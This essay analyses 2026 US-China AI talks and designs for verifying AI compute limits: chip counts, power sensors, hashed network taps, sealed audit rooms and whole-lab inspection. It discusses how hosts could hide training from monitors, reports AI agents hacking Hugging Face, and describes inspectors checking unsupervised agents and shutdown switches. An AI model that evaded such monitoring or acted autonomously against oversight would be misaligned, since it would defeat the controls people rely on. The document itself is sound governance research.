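On 20 September 2026 Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Bessent came closer to demanding assurance than any other American official in these reports, but he did not ask for evidence about Chinese models or data centers.

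Xi arrived in Washington that week, and at the end of the visit each government published its own version of their agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Chinese text has the same two commitments but calls the technology AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) adds that the next round of the dialogue would take place in November.

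Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Yet two months after the proposal, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A government that warns a rival about its own accidents reveals some information in doing so. In July 2026, almost 700 agents (AI programs that act on their own) built on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official American warning could have helped China defend itself against a similar attack, but it would also have revealed to Chinese officials something about what American models could do.

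The channel also gives neither government a way to check that the other is reporting every incident. China would have a fair chance of noticing an attack on its own networks, but an accident that stayed inside an American laboratory could remain secret. The channel is therefore a way to manage crises but can do little to verify good behavior.

An alert system for AI safety requires little of either side. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that it does not depend on the two countries trusting each other first. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963, while they were still arguing over how many test-ban inspections to allow. But a channel works only if somebody answers. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed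 the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

At the September summit, the two countries also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the visit produced no major breakthroughs.

### What November added

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Shared testing methods could later help the two governments verify a limit on dangerous capabilities, which would be hard if they measured those capabilities differently. But Bessent did not suggest that either side would test the other's models.

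Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on several subjects, including "super intelligence" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports that the leaders agreed to establish such guardrails. It adds that they did not discuss a specific definition of superintelligence, and that the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports just before they met. Xinhua's account does not use the phrase "minimum guardrails".

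The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's account contains only Xi's general remark about human control, so it does not confirm the agreement Bessent described.

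*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side explained how the understanding would work. The understanding covers much more than the Lima statement, and both sides could be more tempted to break it. An army that lets AI choose and strike targets without waiting for a person might react faster than one that waits. An inspector who saw a human operator at a console would learn little, because the host could change the software after the visit.

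| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Monitoring or inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing concrete | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Each side reports its own incidents, with no inspection |
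| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | None announced |

### Who is asking for verification

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that governments would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories believed that companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would bring serious risks, so they wanted governments to be able to slow it if necessary. They did not ask for immediate inspections, and IFP notes that the request was general enough to cover many policies.

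Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was more specific. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.
2. They build systems to verify each other's commitments.
3. They set up a global system of alerts.

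The United States and China agreed that week on a two-country version of the alerts, but not on the ban or the verification. Amodei's example of an easy agreement might also be hard to verify, since governments have made little progress on checking compliance with the existing biological weapons ban.

Amodei had already called for a slowdown to improve safety in an essay published on 12 September. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, he argued that stricter regulation of the most advanced AI would require the United States and China to cooperate.

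Stricter American rules might ease the Chinese concern about weak regulation in the United States. But Chinese officials would still have to take the American government's word that its companies were complying, unless an agreement gave them evidence of their own.

IFP analysed the employees' letter and made 23 recommendations to American policymakers. One is to use the dialogue with China to prepare for verification. The two governments would discuss which technologies they might use and whether they or a third party should do the checking. IFP wants the tools to exist in case automated AI research becomes dangerous enough to need a limit, but it does not call for one now.

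It also recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power on their own. These national technical means for AI would let the United States learn more about China without giving China any access in return.

### Fear of China and fear of the technology

Amodei and IFP both treat China as a threat. In the September essay Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world". IFP devotes seven recommendations to extending the American lead, mainly through tighter chip controls and better protection against theft. Both also fear what the technology itself could do, and both want verification.

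Trump also presents AI as a contest with China, but he has dismissed fears that AI could threaten human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. His administration has sought to preserve the American lead and has not publicly asked for verification. Chinese leaders and state-backed media initially dismissed Amodei's warnings too, seeing them as an attempt to help the United States.

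The comparison suggests that security framing raises demand for verification when people see both the technology and the rival as dangers. People who fear only the rival can respond by trying to stay ahead, but those who also fear the technology have a reason to want limits on both countries, and therefore proof that the rival is keeping to them.

But these people differ in other ways. AI company employees see new models before the public does, and their employers have commercial interests. Roytburg points out that well-funded companies would find it easiest to meet the testing and verification requirements that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, support. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not join their call for new rules. The demand for verification could therefore reflect expert knowledge, business strategy or long-held concern about safety, as well as security framing.

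Researchers could separate these influences with an experiment that presents AI to some participants as a matter of national survival and to others as an ordinary commercial technology. Each group would then say how much inspection of China it would demand and how much Chinese inspection it would accept at home. The official texts, proposals and news coverage of these talks cite no survey or experiment of this kind. Without one, there is no direct evidence that the framing itself increases support for verification.

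### Accusations of theft

The United States has shown that it fears losing AI secrets to China. In June 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model to help create Kimi K3. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

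The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the administration also pressed the American company Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China.

A government with these suspicions would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors, but the accusations do not mention inspectors. A company can distil a model from abroad by sending it large numbers of questions and training on the answers. The questions pass through the American company's systems, so that company can look for suspicious patterns. A promise not to distil might therefore be partly checkable without anybody entering China, although a determined company could spread its questions over many accounts.

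Model weights are even more sensitive. IFP calls them the "crown jewels" and says AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing them. It wants the government to develop security guidelines and test them in a secure data center.

The harm an inspector could do depends partly on how well a model's weights are protected from theft. If Chinese hackers can already steal them remotely, a supervised visit may add little danger, just as accepting satellite monitoring in 1972 added little when the satellites were already overhead. As companies improve their defences against hacking, visitors would account for more of the remaining risk, which could make a government more reluctant to admit inspectors unless it also found safe ways to host them.

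### Has either government refused inspectors?

China has objected to American technology that could monitor Chinese computing. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the chip maker Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. American lawmakers had proposed that exported AI chips be able to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

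IFP supports a bill that would require such location checks and says the checks could protect privacy. The checks are meant to stop smuggling that evades American export controls. China has never agreed to those controls, so we can't infer from its objection whether it would accept similar monitoring under an agreement that also limited the United States.

Much of what people say about future refusals is a prediction, as the table shows.

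| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The United States rejects global rules on AI | Documented in Trump's statements of September and November 2026 |
| The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips | Documented in its export controls |
| China opposes measures that would stop it catching up | Reported by Lim and Kok |
| China would refuse foreign inspectors in its data centers | Assumed, with no request or refusal in the official texts |
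| The United States would refuse Chinese inspectors | Assumed, though its accusations of theft make this plausible |

Both governments will probably be reluctant to allow inspections. A Chinese data center may serve the state as well as a company, and Chinese inspectors in an American one would alarm officials who already accuse China of theft. But this expectation could be wrong, as a similar one was during the INF talks. American officials, used to Soviet refusals, were surprised in 1987 when Gorbachev offered more inspection than they were willing to accept.

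### No limit to inspect

A simpler explanation is that inspection is absent because neither government has accepted a limit that would need it. In early September 2026 both signed the Carolina Principles, which discourage countries from making AI-specific rules. Trump told the UN General Assembly later that month that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He wrote on the morning of the White House summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said China agreed. The United States still held this position in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

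Trump's stated reason was that slowing down would help China catch up. He did not say that China might cheat on a limit or that inspectors would learn American secrets. This fits a government that sees no benefit in the limit, which would explain the absence of inspection even if the government had no fear of exposing secrets.

China has its own reason to be wary of a simple cap. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and a lead of roughly eight months in capabilities. A freeze at current levels could preserve that lead, much as the 1964 missile freeze would have preserved American nuclear superiority, so China might reject one even without inspections. It might prefer limits that set the same ceiling for both countries and left it room to reach that ceiling.

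The two governments would also have to decide what they were limiting. Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected them to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier (most advanced) AI model. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular exchanges between technical experts and postponing red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

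This explanation fits the public record better than the argument about inspection does, but it does not rule that argument out. Officials who believe China would never accept adequate inspection have little reason to propose a limit, and from outside, their silence would look the same as a lack of interest. The private papers that revealed British fears in the 1930s and American fears in the 1960s became public only decades later, and the equivalent papers on AI are still secret.

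Following IFP's advice would at least remove one obstacle in advance. American engineers began working on ways to monitor missile factory gates in 1983, just after the INF talks collapsed, and negotiators needed them four years later. If the United States and China ever decide they want a limit on AI, they may have much less time to develop ways to check it.

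## Designs for checking AI limits without exposing models or research

Researchers have designed several ways for rival countries to check each other's AI work while revealing very little. Daley's test case is useful for comparing them. In it, the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a set amount of compute in advance and let a joint technical body monitor it. Large runs would be allowed as long as they weren't secret, so both countries could keep developing stronger models, but each would have warning of what the other was building.

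The agreement would need a threshold. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, mention a US executive order that temporarily required reports on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. If a developer has 100,000 chips and each performs $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, a run of that size takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{100{,}000\times 4\times10^{14}} = 2.5\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds, or about 29 days.}$$

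With 10,000 chips it would take more than nine months. A verifier who knows how many chips a country has can therefore work out how quickly the country could reach the threshold, but not whether it is doing so.

### What a monitor would need to see

The joint body might ask for four kinds of information, and each could also give away something else.

| Information | Use in checking the agreement | What else a rival could learn |
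|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | How quickly a country could reach the threshold | Its total computing power and most important sites |
| Power use | How long and how hard the chips have worked | How often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its equipment is |
| Network traffic | Whether many chips are working on one task | How a developer organises a large run, and any data that is not encrypted |
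| Records of the work | What the chips actually did | Model weights, training methods, customers' data, and military or intelligence work |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider records of the work much more sensitive than chip counts, because a competitor could use weights and algorithms directly. They acknowledge that an enemy could choose targets from a list of data centers, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

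A rival could also piece together facts that look harmless on their own. Daley warns that even a narrow compliance report, combined with satellite images, hiring and publications, could help a rival work out a developer's schedule for its next models.

### Four questions and six layers

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and divided the verifier's job into four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as declared?
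2. Did it follow the rules?
3. Did known data centers do any undeclared work?
4. Does the country have large groups of chips that it has not declared?

The verifier has to answer all four questions well, because a country that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever one the verifier answered worst. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four.

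| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep signed records of what they run | Current chips are probably not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Separate devices log data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals | Readings are imprecise |
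| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Those who know may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff | Staff may lie |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. A large AI project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini named 1,254. Baker and colleagues expect secrecy to become easier if AI takes over more of the engineering. They suggest limiting interviews to a narrow, agreed list of questions, because interviews could expose research.

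### From satellites to chip counts

Satellites, already in orbit, are the least intrusive tool. They can help find large data centers, but a data center looks the same from above whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University, therefore think that outside observation has limited use for checking rules on computation. By contrast, SALT I limited missile silos, which satellites could count in 1972.

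Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking advanced chips rather than searching for secret data centers. These chips come from a narrow supply chain, so a verifier could follow them from the factory onwards. The verifier could also check a chip's rough location by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

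Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes tracking methods that the United States could introduce in about a year. These would help enforce American export controls, which China has never accepted. They would not cover chips made by China, so an agreement between the two countries would need more reciprocal methods.

Inspectors could also visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to show whether anyone moves them. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. Nuclear inspectors already monitor sites this way on a large scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency as saying it uses more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world.

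A chip count reveals nothing about models or research, but it would show a rival how much computing power a country has, which the rival could otherwise only estimate. A country with fewer chips than its rival believed might object to a count, much as British ministers in the 1930s did not want France to see how little war material Britain had.

Counting chips shows what a site could do, but not what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest narrowing this gap by limiting how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips. Training a large model on many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires very little. A group of 128 chips might therefore have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The verifier would need to inspect the cables and equipment, but not any code. A country could accept this limit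 at most of its data centers and allow closer monitoring at only a few.

### Measuring electricity

Two studies from late 2026 tested how much a verifier could learn from a chip's electricity supply. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded more than 23 hours of activity. Software learned to recognize permitted activity, here answering queries and sitting idle, and then flagged anything unfamiliar.

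The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson tried five ways of disguising it. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, Kimpson used a small model on a single chip and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work.

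At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so a verifier could probably ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips changing together. Somebody would still need to show that this works in a real data center.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried to measure how much work a chip did, rather than what type. Their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips suggest that power readings alone only weakly limit how much work could be hidden. In the worst case, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. When the verifier could also repeat the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions were in place, the most that could remain hidden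 fell to 5.9%.

If that lower figure held for the 100,000-chip site, a secret run of $10^{26}$ operations would take about 16 months instead of 29 days. Some hidden work would still be possible, but it would be hard to gain much from it. However, the lower figure depends on repeating the declared work, which requires access to much more sensitive material than a power reading does.

### Network taps and repeated calculations

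A network tap is a device that copies data as it passes through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable that connects an AI cluster to the outside world. In combination with a later audit, the system would work like this:

1. A tap copies the data entering or leaving the cluster.
2. The verifier's device turns each portion of data into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the data would change the code, but nobody can use the code to reconstruct the data.
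3. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The host receives the same hashes and recalculates them, to make sure that the device is not sending anything else.
4. The host stores the original data on its own site.
5. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random. The host puts the matching data and the model into a secure room, where computers repeat the calculation.
6. The verifier learns whether the results match and whether the work followed the rules.

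The hashes stop the host from changing its story later. The verifier doesn't need to repeat everything either, because a random sample is enough. If a fraction $p$ of the records are false and the verifier checks $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of catching a host that falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data center, so the cost of auditing a very large site could stay modest.

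This assumes that repeating a calculation gives the same answer, but AI calculations can vary slightly from one run to the next. Cankaya and colleagues treat this variation as a separate problem. Their taps also monitor only the edge of the cluster, so they would not directly stop secret work inside it, though they would make it hard to get the results out.

The design works better for models already in use than for training. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the approach, explains that each answer has a clear input and output, whereas training can run for long stretches between saved versions of the model. Checking one stretch might mean using the whole data center to repeat it. A comment on an earlier draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, recommends starting with models in use and auditing newly trained ones afterwards.

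This is less of a problem than it seems for the agreement in our example. Most data centers would declare no large training runs, and the verifier would need to confirm that their chips were busy with something else. A system that checks answers to customers could help. Only the few declared runs would need a method designed for training. But a later audit can't replace checks during a run. Daley points out that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after somebody has copied the finished model.

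### A sealed room that reports only a verdict

Repeating a calculation requires the model's weights, so both countries must trust the room where it happens. Baker and colleagues suggest splitting control of a small computing cluster between the two. The verifier would provide and guard the computers, so it could trust the results. The host would control everything that left the room, so it could be confident the weights stayed inside.

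Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center" for these private calculations, together with simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers. Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, would keep the audit room on the host's site, so that confidential data would never leave, even in encrypted form. That should reassure the host, but the verifier would have to protect its equipment inside its rival's facility.

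In August 2026, the American institute AVERI tested a simpler version with Google. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI ran safety questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google the questions. Both sides first approved the code, then sent the encrypted weights and questions into a secure part of Google's computing system. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

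The test shows that a company can let outsiders examine a commercial model without handing it over. It is much weaker evidence that rival states could do the same. Google was cooperating, the test measured how the model behaved rather than how much compute went into training it, and it took place on Google's own system. Chinese and American officials would have little reason to trust secure hardware from a company in the other's country.

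### How close the designs are to use

| Design | What the verifier receives | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Whatever it can learn from outside | In use |
| Chip counts and cameras | Numbers, locations and images | Could start at once, if governments agreed |
| Power sensors | Electrical readings or alarms | Early experiments on chips |
| Network taps | Hashes | Published design, with pilots under way |
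| Sealed audit room | A verdict | Tested with a cooperating company, but not between rival states |

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on the computations inside data centers, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, they assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work. But they expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years.

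Other estimates are shorter but cover less. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The target in Cankaya's draft is a complete system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and that engineers could install within weeks or months. Nobody has built the design at full scale. Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip in a data center, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

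Work on prototypes has started. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds these systems, describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running another test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo reported no results from either project, so its account doesn't show how well the prototypes work.

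In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers jointly assess approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They consider these approaches complementary, though the methods vary in maturity. They say that finding arrangements both countries would accept will require more research, testing, and discussion with officials and companies. Researchers from the two countries can evidently agree on how to describe the problem, though they do not speak for their governments.

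Writing better rules could still be the harder part. Cankaya doubts that total compute reveals enough about what a developer is doing, and wants records detailed enough to identify each piece of work. Such records could support many more kinds of agreement, including a ban on certain uses of AI. But they would also expose far more sensitive material to the monitoring system, most of which the agreement in our example would not need.

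### Why better monitoring might not bring agreement closer

Daley agrees that these tools could help, but argues that they could also set off a loop:

1. A government fears what its monitoring data could reveal, so it restricts the data.
2. The verifier has less to go on and can't rule out cheating.
3. Critics in the verifier's country use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard.
4. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid.

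Advances in AI could speed this up, because software that is better at finding violations in the data is also better at finding secrets there.

A repeated calculation might not match the original because of cheating, a damaged chip or a mistake in the test. Cankaya cites the false confidence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against reading too much into unclear evidence, and wants both countries to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. Without such a procedure, a host could pass off cheating as a malfunction or be falsely accused because of a bug.

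Daley's loop is a prediction, since no agreement of this kind exists, though Iraq and the inspectors went through something similar in the 1990s. But better monitoring can reduce the demand for access, as when improved seismology let Kennedy ask for fewer test-ban inspections. Whether the loop starts therefore depends partly on whether the verifier's government wants an agreement.

### Which designs keep secrets separate?

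Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring is filterable if it separates the evidence of compliance from everything else, and if the host can check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. The X-ray machine at the Votkinsk missile plant came close to being filterable, although the Soviets still worried about what it recorded. In the bargaining model, a filterable system would bring the harm from inspection, $s$, close to zero.

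The host can choose where cameras point and review the pictures, but a picture may still include something the host didn't mean to show. Power readings are a greater risk to secrecy if the verifier takes them off the site, because they show how a laboratory's activity varies over time. They would reveal much less if they stayed on the site and the verifier received only an alarm.

The network taps do better because the host can recalculate every hash before it leaves. This meets both parts of Daley's test, provided the device has no other way to send information. The verifier's device handles the raw data, so the host still depends on guards, shielding and inspections to make sure nothing else gets out.

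A sealed room can limit leaks even further. A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit, so 10,000 audits a day would release no more than 1.25 kilobytes. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about two million years. The verdicts could still reveal valuable information, such as whether a laboratory uses a particular method, if the questions were well chosen. Both countries would therefore need to agree on which questions the tests may include, and Baker and colleagues suggest limits on how the tests can use the model.

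Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole system could be filtered against a hostile state. A filter also covers only what passes through it, so it can't stop a country's intelligence services from combining the verdicts with information from other sources.

No design could hide the declarations themselves, because the agreement in our example exists to give each country warning of the other's large training runs. Filterability can protect the weights and methods behind a declaration, but each government would still have to think that learning about the other's runs was worth disclosing its own.

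### Sharing the research but distrusting the hardware

Rivals might be able to develop verification methods together before they agree on any limits. As a precedent, Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification. Daley cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of joint or parallel tests.

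Technical proof also has some Chinese support. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written for a Tsinghua University centre, Dong argues that modern cryptography can show outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is a scholar's opinion rather than Chinese policy, but it is close to what the American and European designers want to build.

However, verification research can also create security risks. Kimpson and colleagues note that observers have used physical signals from chips to work out the structure of AI models, so better sensors for inspectors could also help spies. Baker and colleagues see a similar problem with publishing the details of a monitoring system, which lets more people find its faults but could also help someone cheat.

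Rivals could probably share some of the work fairly safely, such as how often a sensor raises false alarms or how to repeat a calculation exactly. They would be much less willing to reveal weaknesses in chips their armies use. Daley suggests that a panel that they all trust could assess the sensitive questions, keep its methods private, and publish its conclusions along with the remaining uncertainty.

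Distrust of hardware may be harder to overcome. Chips that monitor themselves would provide the most detailed evidence, but Baker and colleagues report that small teams have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' products. Manufacturers cannot easily repair a fault in the physical chip, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

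A state might also deliberately hide a weakness in a chip. A survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture provides enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms control talks. China's complaint about possible backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip suggests that the same suspicion would arise over AI.

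Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem by letting each country use its own chips. An optical splitter, which contains no electronics, sends the same light signal to both countries. Each processes its copy separately and compares the result with the other's. Neither has to trust the other's chips, but both must be sure that the cables go where they should and that nobody has added another connection.

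That requires people on the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI computing. Seven use on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections. Cankaya expects guards or cameras to watch the monitoring equipment, and occasional inspections to check it. A host could use managed access, as chemical plants do, to limit what these visitors saw, because they would mainly need to examine cables, seals and doors rather than code or research notes.

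## The proposal to place rival inspectors inside AI companies

The monitoring designs that would protect secrets best are not ready to use. Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the American Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments need not wait for those designs. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place human inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They accept that inspectors would learn company secrets, because they think a determined state can steal those secrets anyway.

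### What the inspectors would see

Inspectors would work beside employees in offices and data centers, examine the hardware and question staff. They could also read company messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so a company could give inspectors permission to read these records. Inspectors might use AI agents to search all this material for possible violations.

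The inspectors would see about as much as a company's head of security but could not operate its systems. Choussat and Khoja do not say whether the inspectors could see model weights.

This access would let inspectors check limits that a chip count or a power meter could not.

| Limit | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|
| No AI systems designing their own successors | Which jobs use the most compute, what they are for, and how long AI agents work unsupervised |
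| Restricted post-training (further training that improves a finished model's skills) | Which skills the training data targets, and how much the model improves |
| Some data centers only run existing models | Whether the equipment could still train a new one |
| Working emergency shutdowns | Whether the switch turns the AI off quickly |

Choussat and Khoja also expect inspectors to limit how long agents work alone and to prevent AI systems from starting training runs. Inspectors with read-only access could do neither, so the company or its government would have to act on their reports.

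Inspectors at known laboratories would not find a secret one. To rule out secret laboratories, verifiers would get production and sales records from chip makers and compare the total number of chips with the number at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check.

### Do the secrets already leak?

Choussat and Khoja point out that AI researchers often change jobs, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company messaging systems. A foreign government can also bribe or threaten insiders, hack networks, or plant spyware in hardware before the company buys it. If a rival can learn most secrets in these ways, inspectors add little harm. This framing is sensible because the important quantity in the bargaining model is how much more a rival learns with inspection than without it.

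Some capabilities do leak. Mahmood (2026) testified to a congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which suggests that DeepSeek had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on.

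But a company that trains on answers from a rival's model copies only the finished model's behavior. Work logs could contain the training code, the plans for the next model and the experiments that failed. A list of failed experiments is valuable because a competitor can avoid repeating them.

Legal access is also more reliable than theft. A spy may get an old or incomplete file, and the company can fix the security flaw once it notices. An inspector with read-only permission could not change the code but could still read and remember the current version, ask the engineer who wrote it what it does, and come back the following week.

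Whole-lab inspection is useful even if laboratories leak as badly as Choussat and Khoja think, because intelligence services may not be able to tell from leaks whether a rival is cheating. Stealing a method may take only one good document, but ruling out a forbidden project requires confidence that nothing is missing. Inspectors therefore need to see much more than a thief does, so inspections would expose more than the leaks do.

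As with model weights, better security would increase the risk that inspection adds. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of stealing a particular method within a year, and that inspection makes it certain to learn the method. Inspection then adds 20 percentage points to the risk. If better defences cut the chance of theft to 30%, inspection adds 70 points. So if the stronger security that IFP recommends worked, it would make whole-lab inspection harder to accept. Choussat and Khoja reply that keeping out a determined state would remain enormously difficult even after companies fixed the obvious weaknesses.

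### What each country would give up

The United States would probably expose more valuable research, because its companies are ahead. But Chan, in written testimony to the same committee, described Chinese policymakers and companies as more focused on other goals, such as efficient models, than on a single race to human-level AI. American inspectors might therefore learn something useful too.

Choussat and Khoja expect a rival to catch up in research methods whether or not it has inspectors. Even then, the United States would keep its large advantage in computing power. That advantage might reassure American officials but make a slowdown unattractive to China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to get an agreement.

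In the bargaining model, the leader would give its rival something in return for slowing down, and for China that could include access to American research. But an American government that accuses Chinese companies of stealing this research would have to explain why it was giving the research away. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about access, security and relative advantage could disrupt even the current talks, which involve no inspections.

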